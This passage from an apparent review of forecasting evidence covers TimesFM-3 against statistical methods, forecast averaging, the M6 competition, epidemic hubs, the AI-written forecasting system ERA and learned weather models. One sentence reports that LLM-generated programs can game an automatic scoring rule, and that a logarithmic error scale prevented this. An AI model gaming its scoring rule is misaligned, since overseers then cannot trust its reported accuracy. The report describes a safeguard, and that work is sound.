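| ARIMA with drift | Wanders upwards | Close to the best statistical method's |
| Seasonal ARIMA | Has a seasonal pattern that changes over time | Clearly worse than ARIMA's from 48 observations |
| Exponential smoothing | Has a trend and a seasonal pattern | Somewhat worse than ARIMA's from 48 observations |
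| Level shift | Jumps once to a new level | Slightly better |
| Logistic growth | Rises along an S-shaped curve | Depends on the length |
| Intermittent demand | Is zero about 70% of the time | Depends on the error measure |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | Alternates between calm and turbulent periods | About equal |

For each of the 36 combinations, Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided every method's average MASE by that of the most accurate method, so the best method has a ratio of 1. The last column leaves out the two seasonal processes with 24 observations, which cover only two seasonal cycles.

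| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Simple average of three | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while each statistical method's error was at least 2.2 times that of the best method in at least one combination. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 of the 36 combinations, and each of the five statistical methods was the most accurate in at least one of the other 20. A forecaster relying on statistical methods would therefore have had to know which one to choose each time.

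TimesFM-3 beat the simple average in 27 of the 30 statistically significant comparisons, and it beat Comb, the M4 benchmark, in all 29. It won 11 against automatic ARIMA and lost 9. The test was unlikely to detect differences smaller than about 6% in any one combination, so this result does not show that TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA are equivalent.

### Why the simple average did badly

With two years of monthly data, automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing almost never chose a seasonal model. On data generated by an exponential-smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast, which has no parameters to estimate. This weakness also affected the simple average, whose worst ratio, 3.00, came from a case with two seasonal cycles of data.

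On the process with a changing seasonal pattern, longer histories made Theta worse. It estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history, and its MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200. Theta had a third of the weight in the average. Taking the median instead of the mean did not help overall.

A software fault also contributed to the average's ratio of 2.08, which comes from the process with a changing seasonal pattern at 96 observations. Exponential smoothing had a MASE of 2.41 there, but the same method in another software package had a MASE of 1.04. Someone checking the forecasts would probably have noticed the fault, but the study tested forecasting without such checks.

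On the process with a changing pattern, ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's when the data covered at least four seasonal cycles. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an explanatory variable made it less accurate in most of the seasonal cases. When a series has a stable structure and enough history to estimate it, a model with the right form can still clearly outperform a pre-trained one.

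### How far the simulation can be trusted

Ebrahim and El-Kotory wrote down the processes, methods, tests and five predictions before making any forecasts. None of the five predictions held up completely. They had expected the simple average to beat every individual statistical method and to be the hardest method for TimesFM-3 to beat, but ARIMA beat the average and was harder for TimesFM-3 to beat. They finished the plan 22 minutes before the first forecasts, according to the files on their own computer, but archived it publicly only after the forecasts existed. They thought of the worst-case ratio only afterwards, so it was not one of the planned tests.

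That ratio depends on which methods are in the comparison. In a second simulation, with randomly drawn parameters, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.56 and the lowest worst ratio among the statistical methods was 2.12. When the statistical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being given the cycle, these figures fell to 1.55 and 1.58, although the statistical forecasts had not improved. With 24 observations, the seasonal naive forecast no longer had the cycle, so ARIMA's error was compared with that of a weaker best method.

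The result also does not apply to pre-trained models in general. The worst ratios of four other such models ranged from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, about the same as ARIMA's or higher.

### Long horizons and intermittent demand

TimesFM-3 lost its worst-case advantage at long horizons. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory extended the forecasts to 48 steps and excluded the logistic process, ARIMA's worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.41, compared with 1.80 for TimesFM-3.

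The pre-trained models failed more seriously on the logistic process. With 200 observations, the series had levelled off near a value of 200 when the forecasts began, and it stayed there, but all three pre-trained models in this test forecast a decline. At the last step, the average forecast was 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last value on this process. The study could not establish why the models forecast a decline. A user can easily catch such an error by comparing a long forecast with the recent level of the series.

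On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22–26% lower than that of the best general-purpose statistical method. But MASE favours forecasts of zero when most values are zero, and always forecasting zero had an even lower MASE. TimesFM-3's point forecasts were too low, so a shop that ordered according to them would keep running out of stock. Averaging the model's nine quantiles removed nearly all of this bias, but the resulting forecast was no better than the mean of past sales. The quantiles of past sales also had a slightly lower quantile loss than TimesFM-3's quantiles. Demand in this test was independent from one period to the next, which is the best case for such simple benchmarks.

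### Real data: M4 and recent economic series

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also tested the methods on 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least 120 observations in their training periods, and on 101 monthly US economic series. For the economic series, the methods forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from data up to December 2024. TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data end in November 2023, so the model should not have been trained on the outcomes. The table gives average MASE. The four rows for the official M4 test use the same series and test period, with the history cut to different lengths.

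| Test | TimesFM-3 | Simple average of three | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, up to three forecast origins | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.923 |
| M4 official test, full history | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| M4 official test, last 96 observations | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.979 |
| M4 official test, last 48 observations | 0.961 | 0.955 | 1.019 |
| M4 official test, last 24 observations | 1.046 | 1.096 | 1.175 |
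| Economic series, 2025–2026 | 0.607 | 0.556 | 0.540 |

With full histories, TimesFM-3 and the simple average were practically tied on M4, so the average's weakness in the simulation did not carry over to these series. Real series mix trend, seasonality and noise, whereas several of the simulated processes were designed to be difficult for particular methods. The researchers could not use the simulated results to predict which method would do better on an individual M4 series.

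TimesFM-3 had an error of 0.862 on OWA, the official M4 score, which was 5% lower than Comb's 0.911. The average of three scored 0.868. But the four-method median from 2018 scored 0.858, so on long monthly series a good average of statistical methods was still as accurate as the leading pre-trained model of 2026. FFORMA, which learns its weights, scored 0.831.

With only the last 24 observations, TimesFM-3's error was 5% lower than the average's and 11% lower than ARIMA's. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, but they agree with the simulation and probably have the same cause. Two years of data is too little to estimate a seasonal pattern reliably, while a pre-trained model has learned from other series what such patterns look like.

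On the economic series, which TimesFM-3 could not have memorised, its average error was 9% higher than the simple average's, although the difference was not statistically significant. A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it forecast that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue much further than they did. Its median error per series was 0.426, close to ARIMA's 0.411. Many of the 101 series move together and the test covers only one 18-month period, so it is much weaker evidence than 101 independent tests would be.

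Speed and licensing also matter to a company choosing a method. In the study, TimesFM-3 took about 25 milliseconds per series on a consumer graphics card and 47 on an ordinary processor, while automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds. Google's licence for TimesFM-3 does not allow commercial use, but TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are free for companies to use.

### Averages of pre-trained models

An average can also include pre-trained models. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) combines seven models with equal weights: automatic exponential smoothing, two kinds of boosted trees, two neural networks, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. It averages the forecasts one quantile at a time, so if two models forecast 90% quantiles of 120 and 140, the 90% quantile of their average is 130. The researchers chose the seven models before seeing any test results.

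Thierry and Rochet's system, which came third on GIFT-Eval, chooses a single model or an equally weighted combination for each of the 97 tasks by testing the candidates on the last part of the training data. The candidates include public pre-trained models and versions that Thierry and Rochet trained further on the benchmark's training data. For 54 tasks, the system chose a combination, usually of two or three models. Thierry and Rochet cite the forecast combination puzzle as their reason for using equal weights, and use the past data to choose the members instead. This is similar to the subset averaging that Elliott and Liao proposed for economic forecasters.

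The best public model in the pool came 23rd on its own, with an average rank of 33.8 across the tasks, compared with 19.4 for the whole system. But the system also gained from the extra training and from choosing a different forecast for each task, so the improvement does not measure the value of averaging. Choosing did not reliably help by itself. Without the extra-trained models and the combinations assigned to particular tasks, the selection procedure had an average rank of 38.0, worse than using the best public model for every task.

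*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) better isolates the effect of averaging. It pairs pre-trained models with Log-HAR, a logarithmic version of the standard volatility model described earlier, and tests the pairs on 50 financial assets. The table gives forecast error relative to Log-HAR alone, so values below 1 are better. TTM is a small pre-trained model.

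| Days ahead | TTM | TTM and Log-HAR averaged | Chronos-Bolt | Chronos-Bolt and Log-HAR averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 1.057 | 1.009 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 1.092 | 1.022 |
| 22 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 1.180 | 1.056 |

The average of TTM and Log-HAR was slightly better than either model alone. The average of Chronos-Bolt and Log-HAR was much better than Chronos-Bolt but worse than Log-HAR. In both pairs, the two models' errors had a correlation of at least 0.95. By the earlier formula for squared errors, if the correlation is 0.96, the average beats the better forecast only when the weaker one's typical error is at most about 2% larger. This study used a different error measure, but its results fit that pattern.

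Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not test an average of TimesFM-3 and ARIMA, but their results on the process with a changing seasonal pattern suggest that the benefit of averaging would depend on the length of the history. With four or more years of monthly data, ARIMA was more accurate than TimesFM-3, so averaging the two would probably improve on TimesFM-3 alone. With two years, ARIMA's error was 73% larger than TimesFM-3's, so giving ARIMA half the weight would probably make the forecast worse.

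## Live forecasting rounds: economic surveys, markets and epidemics

In a live round, forecasters submit their forecasts before the outcome exists, so it can't have leaked into a model's training data, and nobody can test many versions of a method against it and report only the best one. Forecasters also have to work with figures as first published, which hospitals and statistical agencies often correct later.

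Live evidence accumulates slowly, though. A quarterly survey has only 40 rounds in ten years, and the economy may change a lot in that time. Forecasting many series in each round adds less evidence than the same number of independent series would, because the series tend to move together. Suppose two methods forecast hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, and the differences between their errors have a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of locations. By the earlier formula for equivalent independent forecasts, one week's 52 comparisons provide as much evidence as $52/(1+51\times0.3)$, or about 3.2, independent comparisons.

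Researchers often test new ways of combining forecasts on archived live forecasts. These forecasts were made before the outcomes were known, but the researchers choose their combination methods after seeing the outcomes. Winning such a test is therefore weaker evidence for a weighting scheme than winning a live round.

### Can any weights beat the average of European forecasters?

The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since the euro began in 1999. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used past rounds of the survey to test whether any of five kinds of weighting scheme could beat the simple average of the forecasts for GDP growth, unemployment and inflation.

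| Scheme | How it combines the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest |
| Performance-based weights | Gives more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors |
| Least squares | Estimates the optimal weights by regression |
| Bayesian shrinkage | Pulls the estimated weights towards a prior choice, typically equal weights |
| Principal components | Reduces all the forecasts to a few common factors and predicts from those |

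For growth and unemployment, only a few of the schemes beat the simple average. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

Even the improvement for inflation may not last, because when researchers try many schemes, some will probably beat the average by luck. If 20 useless schemes each have an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Genre and colleagues corrected for this with White's reality check, which estimates how good the best scheme would look if none were better than the benchmark. After the correction, they cautioned against assuming that any of the improvements would continue.

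Weights may help more with inflation than with growth. In the US survey, forecasters' errors were less correlated for inflation, so the choice of weights can make more difference. In Qian and colleagues' tests on US forecasts, adaptive weights beat the simple average for inflation but did worse for growth. Other tests on euro-area inflation have also tended to favour weights based on past performance, partly because they limit the damage from a single bad model.

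However, Diebold and Shin found in 2019 that the best weights for the European survey's inflation forecasts change over time. A weighting scheme can therefore perform well on average over ten years and still use the wrong weights in the next quarter. Conflitti and colleagues found optimal weights workable on the same survey, but such weights need not be better than equal ones. In the US survey, estimated weights did worse than the simple average in about half of Elliott and Liao's triplets.

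### Neural networks for US economic growth

GDP figures come out once a quarter, while many related indicators come out every month or every day. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) used neural networks to forecast quarterly US GDP growth from 33 monthly and daily indicators, testing them on past data.

Quarterly data are normally too scarce to train a neural network. Ballarin and colleagues therefore used echo state networks, a type of recurrent network whose internal connection weights are random and stay fixed during training. Training fits only the last step, a penalised linear regression from the network's internal state to the forecast. This leaves far fewer parameters to estimate, but the forecasts depend on which random weights are drawn. Ballarin and colleagues built ensembles of networks with different random weights. In some ensembles, the networks also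 differed in how quickly the effect of past data faded and how strongly the regression penalised large coefficients.

They compared several ways of weighting the networks. Follow-the-Leader puts all the weight on the network with the smallest total loss so far, and splits the weight equally if several are tied. Hedge is a smoother version, in which the weight of network $k$ depends on its total past loss $L_k$:

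$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\eta L_k}}{e^{-\eta L_1}+\dots+e^{-\eta L_K}} .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond to past losses. If $\eta$ is 0, every network gets the same weight, so the simple average is a special case. If $\eta$ is very large, Hedge becomes Follow-the-Leader. With two networks whose total losses are 10 and 11, a learning rate of 1 gives weights of 73% and 27%. AdaHedge, which sets the learning rate from the data, and Follow-the-Leader had substantially smaller squared errors than the single networks or conventional combinations such as the simple average. The ensemble's largest reduction was 54%, but that was relative to the historical mean of GDP growth, a much easier benchmark than a good combination.

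This result seems to contradict the survey evidence, where equal weights were hard to beat, but the theory in the paper suggests why both can be true. Ballarin and colleagues prove limits on regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best member. If one member is better than the rest by a constant expected margin, the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of members, so adding hundreds of mediocre networks does little harm. A smaller margin raises the limit because identifying the best member takes longer.

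Professional forecasters tend to be about equally accurate, so the margin is small. Networks with random connections and different settings could easily include some persistently poor ones, and a simple average would keep giving them full weight. The theory also assumes that each member's expected loss stays constant. Follow-the-Leader can do very badly when the best member keeps changing. If two forecasters take turns being right, it can follow the wrong one in every round, while a simple average would do no worse than usual.

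Evidence from new economic data is less favourable to machine learning. On the 101 US series for 2025 and 2026, TimesFM-3 had a higher average error than the averaged forecasts of three statistical methods, though the difference was not significant. One test of growth forecasts on past data and one short period after a model's training ended are weak evidence that machine learning improves economic forecasts in general.

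### M6: a year of live forecasts for 100 assets

The M6 competition ran from March 2022 to early 2023 and was the first of the Makridakis competitions to score live forecasts over many rounds. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) describe its design and results in *The M6 forecasting competition*. The organisers chose 50 stocks from the S&P 500 index and 50 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. In each of 12 rounds, teams forecast the next four weeks. They knew the assets' names and could use any data, including news.

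Teams did not predict prices. They gave each asset five probabilities, one for each fifth of the ranking of the 100 assets by return. The ranked probability score measures the error of such a forecast:

$$\text{RPS}=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}(F_j-Q_j)^2 .$$

Here $F_j$ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in fifth $j$ or lower, and $Q_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a near miss raises the score less than a distant one.

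The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, which always produces an average score of 0.16. Overconfidence can lead to much worse (higher) scores. A team with no information that predicted a top-fifth finish with certainty every time would average 0.40.

Teams also submitted a portfolio for each round. Makridakis and colleagues scored it by dividing its return by the return's volatility. The benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of all 100 assets. Altogether 163 teams took part from the first round.

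| Result against the benchmark | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts over the year | 38 | 23% |
| Better forecasts in all 12 rounds | 3 | 2% |
| Better portfolio over the year | 47 | 29% |
| Better forecasts and a better portfolio | 11 | 7% |

Among the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks, the most accurate had a forecast error only 2.2% below the benchmark's. Across all teams, the median score was 0.162 and the mean was 0.179, so a typical team was close to the benchmark but some were much worse.

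The 23% share includes both serious entries and others. Twenty-five of the 163 teams submitted the benchmark's own forecasts, so they could not beat it. If a team did not send new forecasts, the organisers reused its previous ones. Thirty-nine teams submitted just once, and only 26 sent new forecasts in every round. All five prize winners for forecasting were among those 26, but across all teams the number of submissions was only weakly related to accuracy.

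Some of the skill was probably real. A team with an even chance of beating the benchmark in each round would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of beating it in all 12. With 163 such teams, the chance that at least one would do so is about 4%, yet three teams in the competition did. A single-period competition like M4 or M5 could not have provided this evidence.

### Why the possible gain was so small

The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all available information. If a forecaster could easily tell which stocks would rise, investors would buy them and their prices would rise at once. Most teams' results in M6 fit the hypothesis, although M6 covered one year and Makridakis and colleagues do not treat it as a test of the hypothesis.

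Volatility is easier to forecast than returns, because turbulent periods tend to last for a while. A volatile stock is more likely than a steady bond fund to finish near the top or the bottom, even if nobody knows which. Suppose an asset has a 30% chance of finishing in each of the top and bottom fifths, a 15% chance for each of the second and fourth, and a 10% chance for the middle one. A forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly will have an average error of 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the benchmark. That is a reduction of less than 3%, about the size of the best results in M6.

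When there is so little to learn, a flexible model is likely to fit mostly noise. The top teams' methods don't show an advantage for machine learning or for the alternatives. Of the most accurate 20% of teams, 14 used machine learning, 12 used time-series methods without it, 3 relied partly or wholly on judgement and 5 did not say. Makridakis and colleagues had expected the best forecasters to use more sophisticated methods than the best investors, but called the evidence inconclusive.

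The benchmark in M6 was an assumption of complete ignorance, so whether a team beat it is not evidence about averages of simple forecasts. In a separate test, Makridakis and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the 138 teams that had submitted something other than the benchmark. This average beat the benchmark, although the typical team did not.

The ranked probability score is a mean of squares, so by the earlier identity the average forecast's score is the teams' mean score minus the spread of their forecasts. Since the mean score was about 0.18 and the average forecast scored below 0.16, disagreement between the teams must have removed more than a tenth of their mean error. Averaging also corrects overconfidence. If one team gives a stock a 60% chance of finishing in the top fifth and another gives it no chance, their average is a more sensible 30%. Overconfidence was common even among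 the 38 teams that beat the benchmark. Outcomes to which they gave a probability well above 30% happened much less often than they had forecast.

An average of only the best 5%, 10% or 15% of teams was more accurate than the winner. Makridakis and colleagues picked those teams by their final scores, so nobody could have used that average during the competition. For portfolios, the average beat the benchmark only after they removed about the worst fifth of teams, again with hindsight.

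Better forecasts did not lead to better investments. The correlation between teams' forecasting and portfolio scores was 0.04, and the teams with the best portfolios did not put more money into the assets they forecast most accurately.

### How epidemic hubs combine forecasts

Epidemics are more predictable than stock returns because today's infections cause next week's. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has coordinated influenza forecasting since 2013. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports that about 30 academic and industry teams submitted weekly forecasts of hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. A similar project, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, began in 2020.

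A hub collects forecasts in a standard format on a fixed schedule. For COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, each team forecast the current week and the next three for 52 states and territories, with 23 quantiles per forecast. The hub scores forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which is proportional to the average pinball loss over the quantiles, so lower is better.

The hub can combine the models' forecasts without a record of their past accuracy. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* describes the version used for cases in that period, which took the median of all the models' forecasts at each quantile. Suppose five models put the 90% quantile of next week's admissions at 80, 100, 120, 150 and 900. The ensemble's 90% quantile is 120, whereas the mean would be 270. The hub repeats this for the other quantiles, so the ensemble's lower and upper limits may come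 from different models.

The hub also publishes a naive forecast as a baseline. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, its point forecast is the latest observed value, and its uncertainty range comes from the size of past weekly changes.

These ensembles include more complex methods than Comb, which averages three versions of exponential smoothing. Among the strongest individual COVID-19 models in 2024–25 were an autoregressive model, a boosted-tree model and an epidemiological model that estimates how many people each patient infects. An ensemble that includes all three already uses machine learning, and its members have more varied errors than Comb's.

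The European hub shows most clearly how an ensemble ranks against its member models. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers 52 weeks and 48 models. The hub used the mean of each quantile until 26 July 2021 and the median afterwards. The ensemble beat most of the models in nearly every country but seldom beat all of them.

### Trained weights and turning points

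From February 2021, the US COVID-19 hub also produced a trained ensemble, which selected models by their recent accuracy and weighted them. It did well for deaths, where accurate models remained accurate, but was less accurate for cases, where the models' skill varied from week to week. The CDC continued to use untrained ensembles for influenza from the 2022–23 season through 2024–25.

This fits the earlier argument that learned weights help only if the better forecasters usually stay better. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so a model that uses recent case counts well has a lasting advantage. Case forecasts have no such early signal, so a model that extrapolates growth will look best while a wave is rising and worst just after it peaks.

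The delay in scoring makes this worse. A forecast for four weeks ahead cannot be scored until four weeks have passed, so the latest scores for that horizon are for forecasts made a month earlier. In a fast epidemic, the wave may have turned since then, and the hub would be giving the most weight to the models that suited the previous phase.

Untrained ensembles also fail at turning points. Suppose weekly admissions have risen from 800 to 1,000, and seven models forecast a rise to 1,250 while three forecast a fall back to 800. The median is 1,250, the same as it would be without the three lower forecasts, while the mean is 1,115. Using the median limits the influence of a broken model, but it also limits the influence of a model that has correctly forecast the peak. Taking the median of the models' lower quantiles has the same effect, so the ensemble's range may also leave out a fall that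 a minority of the models forecast. If no model forecasts the turn, no set of positive weights that add up to one can produce it.

The US hub's main ensemble originally forecast cases up to four weeks ahead and hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead. In September 2021 the hub cut these horizons to one week and 14 days because the longer forecasts had been unreliable. It kept forecasting deaths four weeks ahead.

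### AI-written models and the COVID-19 ensemble

The hubs have become a popular test for systems that write forecasting software automatically. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Google, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA starts with a description of the task, the data and a scoring rule. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it and records its score. ERA then chooses one of the programs written so far and has the language model improve it.

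When choosing a program to improve, the system favors those with high scores, but it also gives each program a bonus that shrinks the more often it is chosen. The system can therefore abandon a stalled line of improvement and go back to an older program. Scores typically stop rising after 300 to 1,000 programs. A better language model helped considerably on an influenza forecasting task, where the search had a validation error of 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93 with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

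Aygün and colleagues tested ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. Before each forecast, ERA searched for the program with the best score over the previous six weeks, then used it to forecast. ERA's average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

They also gave ERA short public descriptions of eight models from the hub and asked it to write its own versions. Six of its versions were more accurate than the originals. ERA then wrote 26 hybrids, each combining ideas from two models, and 11 were more accurate than both. The successful hybrids often combined different kinds of model. One used historical averages for the time of year as a stable base and boosted trees to predict short-term departures from it, much as the M4 winner combined smoothing formulas with a neural network.

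Fourteen AI-written strategies beat the hub's ensemble. But Aygün and colleagues had tried several dozen strategies, and the comparison covered only three weekly rounds, so some would probably have come out ahead by luck.

### Revised data in the retrospective test

The larger problem was that ERA used the hospital figures available on 1 May 2025, when the season was almost over, while the hub's teams had worked with the figures available each week. If a state first reported 100 admissions and later corrected the number to 130, a live forecaster would start from 100 and probably forecast too low. Someone repeating the exercise months later would start from 130 and look more skilful.

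Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed the results in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, using data from Aygün and colleagues. They grouped the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed, and compared the errors of ERA and the hub's ensemble in each group. A ratio below 1 means ERA had the smaller error.

| Later change in the last available figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
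|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

When the figures hardly changed, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. ERA's lead was by far the largest where the first figures had been most misleading. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for 20% of its lead. In those nine, the average WIS was 189 for the ensemble and 88 for ERA. Forecasts from 28 December 2024 alone accounted for 28% of the lead. Reporting is unreliable over the holidays, so revisions are especially large then.

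Bracher and Funk conclude that revised data explain virtually all of the 11% gain. Their table strongly supports this, but a small real advantage is still possible, because ERA was also 8% better where the last figure was revised by only 1% to 5%. Rerunning ERA on the figures available each week would settle the question. Even without any gain, a program written by a language model would have matched an ensemble of expert teams, which Bracher and Funk call impressive.

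The same risk applies to economic forecasts, because governments revise GDP and other statistics for years. A model tested on today's version of past GDP data may start from better data than any forecaster had at the time. Some researchers avoid this by using archived copies of the data from each date.

### The live results of 2025–26

According to Google Research, Google began submitting live influenza forecasts for every US state when the CDC's challenge opened in November 2025, and joined the live COVID-19 forecasting late that year. It also forecast hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection.

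In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that the AI-written forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier test, accept the live result and note that Google's entry topped the leaderboard for each disease. These forecasts could not have used revised data, because Google submitted them before the revisions existed.

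In the retrospective study, ERA selected one program for each forecast, but in the live season Google combined several AI-written programs of different kinds into an ensemble. The live result therefore shows that one combination of forecasts beat another, and it doesn't show that a single AI-written model would have beaten the hubs. It does show that a language model can now write programs good and varied enough to compete with the models of dozens of expert teams when combined.

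Martinson and colleagues also tested parts of the system on past data. An automatic scoring rule can reward a program for exploiting the rule instead of forecasting well, and they found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. On that scale, a forecast that is 20% too high receives the same penalty in a small state as in a large one. They also added an automated judge to check that a program follows the scientific theory it is supposed to use. The system handled RSV despite having little past data to learn from. Human teams would also have had few records for estimating weights.

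All three wins come from one winter in one country, and the diseases share hospitals, reporting systems and holidays, so the wins are not three independent tests. Bracher and Funk point out that the relative performance of epidemic models can change markedly over time. A second season in which one of the diseases behaved differently, for instance by peaking unusually early, would be a harder test for both the AI-written ensemble and the hubs.

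## Weather and electricity forecasting in operation

The strongest case for machine learning is in weather forecasting, because forecasting centres now run learned models every day alongside physics-based ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first learned model into operation in February 2025 and a learned ensemble in July. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Machine learning is compared here with physics models rather than exponential smoothing, and the averages combine many runs of one model or the forecasts of several models.

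### How the two kinds of model forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them in short time steps. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) has cells about 9 km across. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so ECMWF runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting points, and this set of runs is called an ensemble.

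A learned model contains no such equations and is trained mainly on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather made by fitting a physics model to old observations. The model receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state a few hours later, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input, as the recursive sales models in M5 do. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps.

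Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble, part of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The network has 229 million parameters and a grid spacing of about 30 km. ECMWF trained it on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017 and on its own records of the atmosphere for 2016 to 2023. The network generates each ensemble member by adding different random noise internally. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that AIFS runs ten times faster than the physics-based IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

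### Why forecasters score probabilities

Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two equally likely towns and miss the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 mm for both towns, an amount that neither will get. The table compares this forecast with one that guesses which town the storm will hit, and with an ensemble in which half the members put the storm over each town.

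| Forecast | Average squared error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mm for one town, none for the other | 800 | 20 |
| 20 mm for both | 400 | 20 |
| Ensemble, half its members for each town | 400 (for its mean) | 10 |

The last column is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For a forecast with cumulative distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz ,$$

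where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The score equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles, and for a single number it equals the absolute error. Squared error can't separate the blurred forecast from the ensemble's mean, but the CRPS of the full ensemble is half that of the blurred forecast.

Blurring reduces squared error most at long range. Once the starting conditions no longer help, a realistic single forecast is like a random day from the same season. It then has twice the expected squared error of a forecast of the seasonal mean, just as the naive forecast of random daily sales in M5 has twice the expected squared error of a forecast of mean sales.

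Early learned models had the advantage of averaging built in. Their developers trained them to minimize squared error, which made their maps overly smooth, as Lang and Magnusson explain. Comparing such a model with a single run of a physics-based model on squared error partly compares an average with a single ensemble member, which exaggerates the benefit of machine learning. Comparing two ensembles on a probability score is fairer.

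Lang and Alexe (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe a model trained directly on such a score. ECMWF's operational version generates two members, $x_1$ and $x_2$, at each training step. A version of the CRPS that corrects for having so few members is

$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}.$$

The first term rewards members for being close to the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. But this loss is zero whenever the two members bracket the outcome, however far apart they are, so Lang and Alexe use a slightly altered version to avoid this.

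### Scores at the European centre

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned models' medium-range errors were typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based forecasts. For precipitation the gain was about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The new version of AIFS, the learned system, also forecasts waves and snow cover. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report its scores in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

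| Variable | Learned model compared with the physics-based one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air variables | Up to 25% better | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature at 2 m | Better at all lead times | Lang and Magnusson |
| Daily precipitation | Better in the first half of the forecast | Lang and Magnusson |
| Wind at 10 m, measured at stations | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature at about 16 km altitude | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
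| Wave height | Errors about 10% lower | Clare and colleagues |
| Tropical cyclone position | Errors much lower | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Tropical cyclone intensity | Errors generally higher | Haiden and Chevallier |

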